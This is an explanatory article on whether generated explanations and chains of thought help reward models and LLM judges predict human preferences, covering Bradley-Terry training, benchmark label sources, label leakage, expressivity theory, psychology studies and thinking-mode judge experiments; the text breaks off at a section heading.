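# Do generated explanations help reward models predict human preferences?

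## Reward models, preference labels and the uses of an explanation

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Developers need one because many qualities of an answer can't be measured by a formula. A reader can usually tell which of two short stories is better, but no program can check the choice, and asking a reader about every answer that a model produces during training would be slow and expensive. So developers collect a limited set of comparisons, train the reward model to agree with them, and then use its scores in place of the readers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which developers copy the language model, train the copy on the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the original so that its answers score higher. This procedure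 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model that it adjusts is called the policy. Reward models also have a simpler use, best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and developers keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

Some newer reward models write an assessment of the answers before scoring them, which is meant to improve their predictions. Studies of this idea have reached different results, partly because they use the written explanations differently and partly because some of the labels they test against were not made by people.

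### One preference pair in training

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records that one answer to a prompt was preferred to another. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat. Answer A correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Answer B wrongly says that it illustrates quantum entanglement, and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The label marks A as the better answer, but URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model of the time, scored A at 4.48 and B at 4.66. Liu and colleagues attribute the mistake to B's greater length.

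Suppose a model still in training produced those two scores. The standard way to turn them into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. The difference is −0.18, and its sigmoid is 0.455, so the model gives the correct answer a 45.5 percent chance of being the preferred one. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded preference:

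loss = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The loss for this pair is 0.787, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Training then changes the model's parameters to raise r(A) and lower r(B), and the size of this update is proportional to 1 − 0.455. Once the gap has grown to +2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, so the pair has little further effect. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself, and adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

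Most studies test reward models with a blunter measure, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, however small the gap. Liu and colleagues also show a third answer about the cat, which differs from A in one word ("entanglement" instead of "superposition") and scored 4.47. The pair of this answer and A counts as a full success, although the Bradley-Terry probability is barely above one half.

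### Scalar and generative reward models

URM-LLaMa-3-8B is a scalar reward model. Its builders took a language model and replaced the layer that produces the next word with one that produces a number. The model takes a prompt and one answer as input and outputs a score. For the cat pair, its entire output is 4.48 and 4.66, which doesn't show whether physics or length drove the result.

A generative reward model keeps the layer that produces words and gives its verdict as text. For the same pair, it might write that B confuses entanglement with superposition, that A has the physics right, and then "A". The explanation is optional. The model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first produces a bare "A" or "B" and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence in that letter is low. Other generative models grade each answer, say out of ten, without choosing between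 them. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) calls grading answers one at a time pointwise scoring and comparing them pairwise scoring. He also lists a mixed type, the semi-scalar model, which has one output layer for words and another for numbers. It can write an explanation and then give a number that fits the Bradley-Terry formula.

A generative reward model's written grade is coarse. If two answers both get 8 out of 10, the grades give no preference between them, whereas a scalar model can separate them by a hundredth. But a scalar model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through the network. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared published models of both types on RM-Bench and found that the generative models did better on hard pairs and the scalar models did better on easy pairs. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much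 of either lead comes from the written reasoning.

### What an explanation is for

The simplest way to use an explanation is to give it to the reward model along with the prompt and the answer. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a critique of the answer, then scores the answer with the critique included in its input. The explanation may not affect the score, and only a test that removes or swaps it can show whether it does.

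An explanation can also be a training target. Developers take an explanation they consider good and train the reward model to write it by raising the probability of each successive word. This can change the model's scores even when it writes no explanation, because scoring and writing use the same internal layers. If a study trains the model on explanations and also lets it read them when scoring, any gain could come from the training, the reading, or both.

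The third use is to score the explanation itself, so that training favours good explanations. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the explanation to a scorer, and the explanation's score is the logarithm of the probability the scorer then assigns to the recorded preference. If the recorded preference in the cat pair is answer A, an explanation that leads the scorer to give A a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, while one that leads to 0.6 scores −0.51. Another option is to compare the explanation with the reasons human annotators wrote.

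Many generative reward models learn from a less discriminating signal, the verdict reward, which depends only on whether the final choice matches the label. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give 1 for a correct verdict in the required format, 0 for a wrong verdict and −1 for a broken format. A careful analysis of the cat pair and a confused one therefore earn the same reward if both end in "A". Training still changes the explanations, because the model learns to repeat whatever text came before a correct verdict, but nobody has assessed that text.

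### Where explanations come from

A teacher explanation comes from a stronger outside model. For example, Ankner and colleagues had the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write critiques for reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. But after training, unless the teacher critiques every new answer, the reward model has to use its own critiques, which may differ considerably from the ones it was trained on.

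One round of self-generation reduces that mismatch. The developers first train the reward model to write explanations, then have it write new ones for the whole training set, and train the scorer on this fixed collection. Online generation instead samples new explanations from the current model at every training step. Lee and colleagues use this method to train the writer and the scorer together. At each step, the model writes several explanations per example, the scorer learns from them, and the writer learns from how much they helped the scorer.

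Papers on this topic use the term "on-policy" differently. In reinforcement learning, it describes data sampled from the model in its current state. Ankner and colleagues apply it to their single round of self-generated critiques, to distinguish them from the teacher's. Lee and colleagues reserve it for sampling at every step, and object that fixed critiques, even self-generated ones, become increasingly "off-policy" as the model changes during training. A gain from "on-policy" explanations may therefore provide no evidence about online generation.

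Online generation needs reinforcement learning because the model chooses words by random sampling, and gradients cannot pass through that step. Several of the methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. For each input, the model samples a group of outputs; in a generative reward model, each output is an explanation followed by a verdict. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Outputs above the average become more probable and those below it less so. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep training stable. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the model in training.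 GRPO saves the memory for that network but requires more sampling; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups are this large because an output's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same prompt. For the same reason, if the reward depends only on the verdict, the model learns nothing from a pair when its sampled verdicts are all right or all wrong.

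### The test sets and who made their labels

Fresh human preferences are hard to use as a test of reward models because people disagree. Lambert and colleagues note that, because of this disagreement, accuracy on older collections of human comparisons tops out between 60 and 70 percent. Test-set builders have therefore tended to look for pairs in which one answer is demonstrably worse, which changes what the test measures.

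RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, draws on existing material. Some of its chat pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's against that of the much smaller Alpaca 7B. Others pair answers that a language model rated high and low. The safety pairs follow rules about when a model should refuse, and the code and mathematics pairs contrast a correct solution with a faulty one. Human preferences do appear in a fifth section, Prior Sets, but it counts at half weight, and later studies, such as Ankner and colleagues', leave it out. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, consider RewardBench obsolete for strong models, the best of which score above 95 percent. They also found shortcuts in it. In the mathematics pairs, the preferred answers put their result in a box and the rejected ones put it under a heading. In the harder chat section,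 GPT-4 decided some of the labels, which favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *RewardBench*, gives four answers per prompt in five of its six domains. Only one is right, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. It took most of its prompts from real conversations but got its labels in other ways. Two language models had to agree on the labels for factual accuracy, and programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions. A majority vote followed by a manual check determined the mathematics labels, and a rubric and human annotation determined the safety labels. In the Focus domain, answers to a subtly altered version of the prompt count as wrong without anyone having verified each one. Malik and colleagues chose these methods over pairwise preferences because they consider such preferences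 subjective, whether they come from people or models.

RM-Bench controls for style by including a concise, a detailed and a formatted version of each answer. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers. For the chat section, Liu and colleagues had errors inserted into one answer in each pair, and human annotators confirmed the errors. Unit tests and reference answers determined which answer was correct in the code and mathematics pairs.

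Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) moved furthest from measuring preference in *JudgeBench*, which tests whether a judge can pick a correct answer over an incorrect one. They sampled both answers from GPT-4o, using difficult exam, reasoning, mathematics and programming questions. They argue that crowd workers are a poor guide on such questions because they may favour plausible or longer answers. They also show each pair to the judge twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as errors. A generative model that guesses independently each time would therefore score about 25 percent, while a scalar model would score 50 percent by guessing, because it scores each answer alone and cannot contradict itself in this way.

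*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which keeps the two kinds of label separate. One part consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The other, PPE Correctness, takes its labels from benchmarks with checkable answers, such as MATH and GPQA. HelpSteer3 is mainly a training set, but Lee and colleagues hold out some of its science and programming pairs as a test. Three to five people, who were not allowed to use language models, judged each HelpSteer3 pair and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements closest to one another and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely, so the labels record preferences that people largely share.

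| Test set | Size | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs without Prior Sets | Strength of the source model, model ratings, refusal rules, correctness; people verified the pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Model judges, checking programs, votes, rubrics, construction of the answers |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 pairs, each in three styles per answer | Inserted errors, unit tests, reference answers, refusal rules |
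| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Correctness |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Correctness |
| PPE human preference | 16,038 pairs | Votes of 6,120 people |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs | Agreement among human annotators |

Only the last two rows record human preference directly. This matters especially for explanations, because a model that solves a mathematics problem in writing before it chooses should do better on JudgeBench whether or not it has learned anything about what people like.

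In practice, reward models can perform differently on human preference and on correctness. PPE includes a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just prefers the longer answer. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that this baseline agrees with 59.8 percent of human votes on hard prompts, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters, but its average accuracy on the correctness labels is 46 percent, below chance. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model only on HelpSteer3's programming pairs, whose annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. It scored 54.8 percent on JudgeBench's programming questions, against 66.7 percent for a model trained only on the science pairs. The difference is only five of JudgeBench's 42 programming pairs, but Wang and colleagues' explanation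 is also that JudgeBench tests only correctness.

Correctness labels are still somewhat useful for predicting preference. LMArena trained copies of one policy with nine different reward models and let people vote on the results. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of which policies people liked, and average accuracy on the correctness labels also correlated well. For RewardBench, Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation among the top models. With only nine reward models, these correlations can't be very precise.

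The gap is wider for more recent judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives two scores per test set for each of seven current models. All the scores lie between 88.9 and 94.7 on RewardBench 2, and between 59.0 and 66.4 on Arena-Expert, which appears to consist of user votes on expert-level prompts. Some of the shortfall on Arena-Expert must come from disagreement among the voters, which no reward model could predict, but the scores do not show how much.

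## Theory: what an explanation can add to a prediction

A reward model takes a prompt and two answers as input, and it generates any explanation from that input and the random numbers used to pick each word. The explanation therefore can't contain evidence about the annotator's choice that the input lacked. If the explanation still improves the prediction, the model must have been using the input poorly, or must have learned too little about what people prefer.

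### Why an ideal predictor gains nothing

Let S stand for the prompt and its two answers, Z for the preference label, and R for an explanation that a model with fixed weights samples from S alone. Given S, only the sampling noise makes R vary, and that noise has nothing to do with how the annotator voted. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the general rule, the data processing identity. In the present notation it reads:

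I(Z; R | S) = 0, and therefore I(Z; S, R) = I(Z; S)

The first term, the conditional mutual information, measures in bits how much R reduces the uncertainty about Z for someone who already knows S. An ideal predictor can always compute the true probability of each label given the pair, however long that takes. If 85 percent of annotators would choose answer A, this predictor assigns A a probability of 0.85 with or without the explanation. This holds however good the explanation is and however strong the model that wrote it, as long as that model has not seen the label.

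Real predictors have limited time. The clues of a sudoku determine its solution, so in this sense the solution adds no information, but it would help someone who has five seconds to name the digit in one corner. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on what a limited observer can compute. Computation can increase this measure, contrary to the rule above. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) likewise treats any increase in information as relative to whoever uses the computation. Lee and colleagues reward an explanation for raising the scorer's probability of the recorded preference, so they measure how useful the explanation is to that particular scorer.

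### The limit set by disagreement

Even the ideal predictor makes mistakes, because annotators disagree. Suppose that on every pair each annotator independently picks the majority answer with probability 0.85. Two annotators agree when both pick the majority answer or both pick the other one:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

Two annotators agree on 74.5 percent of pairs. The best prediction of a single annotator's choice is always the majority answer, which is right 85 percent of the time. No explanation written from the pair alone can raise that accuracy. The average Bradley-Terry loss also cannot fall below 0.423, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

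A reward model can therefore match an annotator more often than a second annotator would, so the agreement rate is not the ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling also can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone. If annotators were unanimous on half the pairs and split 70 to 30 on the rest, the ceiling would again be 85 percent, but two annotators would agree 79 percent of the time. Combining votes raises the ceiling. If each annotator picks the more popular answer with probability 0.85, as in the original example, the majority of three picks it 93.9 percent of the time. Labels that pool several judgements, as in HelpSteer3, are therefore easier to predict than single votes.

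If the ceiling for predicting single votes is 85 percent, a reward model that already scores 80 percent can gain at most five points, whether from explanations or anything else. A score of 90 percent on a large test set would probably mean that information about the labels had leaked to the model.

### Label leakage

An explanation is not independent of the label if its writer knows the label. This is common, because an easy way to produce explanations is to show a language model both answers, tell it which one people preferred, and ask why.

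Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, both answers are accurate and one is shorter. Annotators choose the shorter one 60 percent of the time, and nothing else in the pairs predicts their choice, so the best possible accuracy from the pairs alone is 60 percent. A writer who knows the labels explains each one with either "The shorter answer is better because it gets to the point" or "The longer answer is better because it is thorough". A predictor trained on the pairs and these explanations can infer the label from the opening words. It reaches 100 percent accuracy on the training data, and the loss is then so small that the predictor learns almost nothing about the annotators' preference for shorter answers.

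At test time the label is unknown, so the model must write the explanation itself. It has learned to imitate explanations of which 60 percent favoured the shorter answer, so 60 percent of its samples favour the shorter answer, whatever the annotator chose. The predictor still relies on the opening words. It is right when the explanation and the annotator both favour the shorter answer (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both favour the longer one (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), so its accuracy is 52 percent. Always choosing the shorter answer would have given 60 percent. Sampling many explanations per pair and taking a majority vote would raise accuracy back to 60 percent, using many times the compute, but nothing would restore it to 100 percent.

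Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, analyse the same quantity, I(Z; R | S), but treat it as a benefit. They reduce an explanation, which they call a rationale, to the answer it supports, and assume that it supports the recorded choice with probability β. At β = 0.5 the rationale carries no information about the label, and at β = 1 it removes all uncertainty about it. In the invented example, each label has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and a rationale with β = 0.9 would remove 0.51 bits. But β describes a writer who has access to the label. If the model writes the rationale from the pair alone, I(Z; R | S) is zero by the information argument, so any positive value is leakage.

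Just and colleagues also conclude that rationales help most where a predictor given only the pair would be overconfident. Their formula doesn't establish this, because it depends only on β and on how evenly people really split on a pair.

An experimenter can check for leakage by hiding the pair and predicting the label from the explanation alone. If these predictions are more accurate than the best predictions from the pair, the writer of the explanation probably knew the label. A stricter check is to have the reward model write every explanation it reads during testing without seeing the label.

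### Extra computation

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. If it produces a verdict immediately, those layers are the only sequential computation behind the verdict. If it writes other text first, that text becomes part of its input, and later computation can build on it. This text is usually called a chain of thought, and an explanation written before a verdict is one example.

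Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove how much this can add. Their results depend on how the number of written tokens (words or pieces of words) grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve |
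| In proportion to log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| In proportion to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input, and nothing that needs memory growing faster than the input |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A machine with a fixed number of states can track the order of five objects through a list of swaps of any length. A transformer can do this too if it writes down the order after each swap, but not if it has to answer at once, assuming that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as most complexity theorists believe. Similarly, in the general proof, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and the attention mechanism looks up what the machine last wrote at its current position.

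The positive results require numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length. Each attention head must divide its weight evenly among the positions it selects and attend only to earlier positions. The normalisation step must be able to act on a chosen part of the network's internal state, which is slightly more than standard transformers allow. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in TC⁰, and notes that its own chain-of-thought models must be given the number of steps in advance.

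Writing more steps continues to add power beyond the linear case. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, under nearly the same assumptions, that increasing the number of steps from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) lets transformers solve strictly more problems, for any reasonable r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, however small. The proof assumes that the extra steps don't help at some level, then pads inputs with blank symbols to show that they wouldn't help at higher and higher levels either. This eventually contradicts the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time.

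For reward models, these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that predicting preferences requires many steps. It clearly can when the task is to trace a program to see which of two solutions is correct, but nobody has shown that choosing the better of two poems does. The theorems also give little reason to expect short critiques to help. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, and a critique that stays at 200 words however long the answers are doesn't grow at all.

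An experimenter could isolate the gain from sequential computation by sorting response pairs by how many dependent steps it takes to check them. The same reward model would then judge each pair immediately, after an explanation, and after meaningless filler of the same length. The filler gives the model extra passes through the network but no written results to build on. If the gain comes from sequential computation, it should increase with the number of steps and mostly disappear when filler replaces the explanation.

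### Knowledge the model has and knowledge it lacks

Writing an explanation can also bring out facts that the model stores but doesn't use in an immediate verdict. A reward model may answer correctly, if asked, that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition, and still give the higher score to the answer that names entanglement. If an explanation mentions the fact, the model can use it when scoring. Replacing the explanation with filler would remove this gain as well, so a different test is needed. The experimenter asks the model about the decisive fact in a separate question, keeps the pairs for which it answers correctly, and adds that fact to the input as a single sentence. If the immediate verdict then becomes as accurate as the one after a full explanation, the explanation helped mainly by recalling the fact.

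A teacher's explanation can supply facts that the reward model never had. If the teacher hasn't seen the label, it too writes from the pair alone, so an ideal predictor would still gain nothing. A smaller model gains because the teacher has learned from other data. But this benefit may have little to do with explaining. In Ankner and colleagues' training, for example, the teacher's critiques also show the reward model which answers a much stronger model considers good. A fair comparison would give one copy of the reward model the teacher's explanations and another only the teacher's verdicts on the same pairs, ideally as probabilities. Only an advantage for the first copy would be evidence that the explanations themselves help. A third copy, trained on its own explanations, would show how much of the benefit requires a teacher.

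### Learning from fewer labels

A preference label contains at most one bit. It records which response was preferred but not whether physics, length or tone was the reason, and a model needs many labels to distinguish these. An explanation can state the reason directly. This would not improve an ideal predictor, which already predicts people's choices as well as possible, but it could help a model trained on only 1,000 labels. A natural experiment is to train models with and without explanations on increasing numbers of labels. If explanations only reduce the number of labels needed, the two accuracy curves should meet once there are enough labels.

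Just and colleagues offer a theorem in support of this idea. It concerns the generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data, and bounds it as follows:

with rationales: √( (2σ²/n) × (I(θ; Z) + δ + η₁) )

without rationales: √( (2σ²/n) × (I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)) )

Here n is the number of training examples, σ reflects how widely the loss varies, and θ is the trained weights. I(θ; S | Z) is the information the weights store about the training prompts and answers beyond their labels. The theorem assumes that a rationale contains little information beyond the label (at most η₁), and that a model trained with rationales stores at most δ about the prompts and answers beyond the labels and rationales. If δ + η₁ is smaller than I(θ; S | Z), training with rationales needs fewer examples for the same guarantee.

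Real explanations fit the conditions badly. "B confuses entanglement with superposition" contains much more than the label, so η₁ is large for the kind of text that might teach a model something. A rationale consisting only of the letter "A" would satisfy the first condition perfectly, and a model that copied the letter would satisfy the second. The theorem would then imply excellent generalization, but only if the model also received the letter at test time. Just and colleagues describe their justification of the second condition as partial. The theorem also compares two upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

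Their experiments are more informative. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by taking the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a reference copy, and multiplying by a constant. It then puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Just and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which trains the policy to write the rationale when told which answer won. At test time the policy answers prompts without reading a rationale, so the leakage in the training text can't mislead it in the way the invented predictor was misled.

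They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on up to 12,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, with rationales written by the same model, and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers. On the Orca dataset, plain DPO levelled off at about a 60 percent win rate against the starting model after 9,000 pairs. The model trained with rationales reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66 percent. It also beat the plain DPO model in more than 60 percent of direct comparisons on both datasets. Rationales from two other small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini, worked about as well, so the gain did not depend on having a much stronger model write them.

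The threefold saving fits the idea that explanations replace labels, but the curves had not met by 12,000 pairs, so explanations may do more than save labels. On Orca, the policy trained with rationales wrote answers less than a fifth as long as those of the plain DPO policy, and Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when rationales mention conciseness. Some of the gain may therefore come from repeatedly stating one simple preference. Consistent with this, the policy learned faster from general rationales, which often named qualities such as clarity and directness, than from detailed ones.

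They also shuffled the detailed rationales among the pairs, and the policy trained on the shuffled ones won less than 1 percent of comparisons against the policy trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the policy trained on the originals won 87 to 10. The shuffled result shows that training on irrelevant text does great damage, since even plain DPO came far closer to the rationale-trained policy than the shuffled version did, but it doesn't show how much relevant text helps. All of these figures measure how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's answers, not how accurately a model predicts human choices.

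### Can stating reasons make a judgement worse?

So far, honest explanations could harm a reward model only by adding sampling noise and wasting computation. Some psychologists have found that putting reasons into words can also harm a judgement. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlations as 0.11 with reasons and 0.55 without. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and both analysing reasons and evaluating every attribute of every course moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler propose that analysing reasons directs attention to poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes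 makes the options look more alike.

A reward model could fail in the same way if its explanations focused on features that are easy to name, such as structure or completeness, and missed the tone that made readers prefer the other answer. But the jam study only weakly supports a general rule. According to the MIT Press Reader, most participants gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, which may have blurred their memory, and they may have adjusted their ratings to match their written reasons. In an early version, five people gave reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a conclusion. The evidence is weaker still for the related claim that people choose better when distracted than when deliberating. In an experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60 percent picked the best option either way.

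The jam study also measured agreement with experts, whereas most reward models have to predict ordinary people's choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) note that thinking about reasons can change people's attitudes. Annotators who must justify their choices, as in HelpSteer3, may therefore record somewhat different preferences from people who just click on an answer, and generated explanations could help predict one kind of label more than the other.

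*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where verbal thinking had made people perform worse. On three of the tasks, the models generally did worse with a chain of thought too. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar fell from 87.5 to 64.4 percent. All six models tested on recognising faces also did worse, although Schooler (2014), who helped discover the face-recognition effect in people, calls it sometimes difficult to replicate.

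The remaining task of the three resembles preference prediction more closely. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned the whole list in 2.9 rounds on average. With a chain of thought, it needed 12.5 and often never finished, levelling off at eight of the ten vehicles, the share that the feature predicted correctly. The deficit disappeared when the model was explicitly told to match licence plates. Reasons for preferences are often rules with exceptions too. For example, "the concise answer is better" is usually right but fails on the exceptions. Just and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo as evidence that explaining aids understanding. Liu, Geng and colleagues draw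 on the same line of research, in which explaining helped people find broad patterns but slowed their learning when the patterns had exceptions.

Reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical inconsistencies from about 53 to 94 percent on one set of sentences, but lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It made no significant difference on a task about tilting cups of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81 to 95 percent when one apartment was clearly best. Liu, Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to keep track of every feature, which people can't do from memory, and they do not claim that models and people think alike. The models date from 2024, but *BrainBench* (2026) and *To Think or Not To Think,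 That is The Question* (2026) still report cases where longer reasoning hurts performance on commonsense questions and on judging what other people think.

The apartment result supports written reasoning less than it may seem to. GPT-4o had rated how each feature would affect an average tenant, and the correct choice was defined as the apartment with the highest average rating. That definition makes listing and adding up features the right method, but a person choosing between two stories may not judge them that way.

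## Judges tested with and without written reasoning

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues used a language model instead of human annotators for some comparisons, and tried having it write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. *RLAIF* (2023) then measured whether this kind of chain of thought made a model's preference labels agree more with people's.

Some newer models make this comparison much cleaner because they can run in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and in non-thinking mode it skips that step. Both modes use the same weights and training, so any difference in accuracy comes from the mode. Most of the studies below use such models as judges, meaning that they prompt a general-purpose model to compare answers without training it on preference labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning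 Is Not Free* that these models learned to reason by solving problems rather than by judging, so reasoning may not help them judge.

### The same weights in two modes

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested open Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges on RewardBench, with and without thinking. The judges received the same instructions in both modes, although the sampling settings differed slightly (a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without). They were given every pair of answers in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first answer couldn't raise their scores.

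Thinking raised the average over RewardBench's four main sections by about ten points at every size, from 51.9 to 62.0 percent for the smallest judge, from 67.6 to 77.9 for the middle one, and from 79.1 to 89.7 for the largest. Accuracy on mathematics and code rose by 19 to 21 points at all three sizes. On the easy chat pairs, the smallest judge gained 19 points and the largest only one, since it already scored 95 percent without thinking. On the hard chat pairs, the smallest judge gained 2 points and the largest gained 19. Accuracy on safety hardly changed except at 4B, where it rose by 3.5 points.

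In Jayarao and colleagues' results, the gap between the modes is largest in mathematics and code at 1.7B and 4B, although they write that it is always largest on the hard chat pairs. The smallest judge scored below 50 percent on hard chat and safety in both modes, so written reasoning did not make up for its lack of ability.

Thinking added only modest computation. Averaged over the sections, the 4B judge used 1.8 times as many arithmetic operations with thinking as without. The highest ratio for any judge was 4.3, for the smallest judge on mathematics and code. The increase must be modest partly because the judge has to process the prompt and both answers in either mode.

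Jayarao and colleagues also tried to improve the non-thinking judge by other means. At 4B, the results were:

| Addition to the non-thinking judge | Gain in average accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 4.5 points | 8.2 times |
| A rubric written for the type of task | 4.9 points | 1.3 times |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 points | 1.4 times, which can't include Claude's own |
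| Three verdicts combined | 0.9 points | 3 times |
| Thinking mode, for comparison | 10.5 points | 1.8 times |

The fourth row only partly tests the theory that explanations help by allowing more computation, because a chain of thought also retrieves facts. Three separate verdicts used more computation than one chain of thought but brought almost no improvement, which suggests that the extra steps have to build on one another. At 4B, the rubric scored 95.3 percent on safety, against 87.7 for thinking. Whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy, and a judge without that policy can't work it out by reasoning.

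Thinking also made the 4B judge's verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Jayarao and colleagues made such changes to 1,000 RewardBench pairs and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. When they swapped the order of the answers, consistency was 83.4 percent without thinking and 91.3 percent with it. When they added a sentence claiming that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, thinking raised consistency from 86.6 to 91.8 percent. Consistency was lowest when another model padded the worse answer with extra words, and here thinking raised it from 73.9 to 83.5 percent. Thinking did not help in every case. On hard chat pairs, for example, naming the supposed author of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, swayed the thinking judge slightly more. These figures complement the accuracy results, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

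On a multilingual version of RewardBench the average rose from 75.57 to 84.45, so the gain isn't confined to English.

### Verdicts that need checking

Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to Qwen3-8B and added JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. Across the three test sets, reasoning again helped most in mathematics and code, where it also required the least extra computation per point of accuracy gained. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

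They then read individual cases to see why. Where a verdict depends on checking something, such as an intermediate step in a proof or whether a program meets all its requirements, the reasoning judge does the check, while the other guesses. Where one answer is visibly better, or the question asks for a single fact, the judge usually chooses the same answer with or without reasoning. Where reasoning makes the verdict worse, the judge considers points irrelevant to the question, and one of these decides the verdict. These are selected examples, so they show what can happen but not how often.

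As judges get larger, their verdicts with and without written reasoning differ on fewer pairs, because larger judges more often get the verdict right without reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues found no decline in the average gain from reasoning as judges got larger, but their largest judge was half the size of Zhang and colleagues'.

How many more tokens a judge uses when it reasons depends heavily on the kind of prompt. With Qwen3-4B, reasoning took 11.2 times as many tokens on the general prompts of Magpie Ultra, but only 3.4 times as many on the safety prompts of WildGuardMix. These ratios are higher than Jayarao and colleagues' because they compare tokens rather than arithmetic operations. They would be higher still if the non-reasoning judge wrote a single letter and only written tokens were counted.

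### How a router decides when to reason

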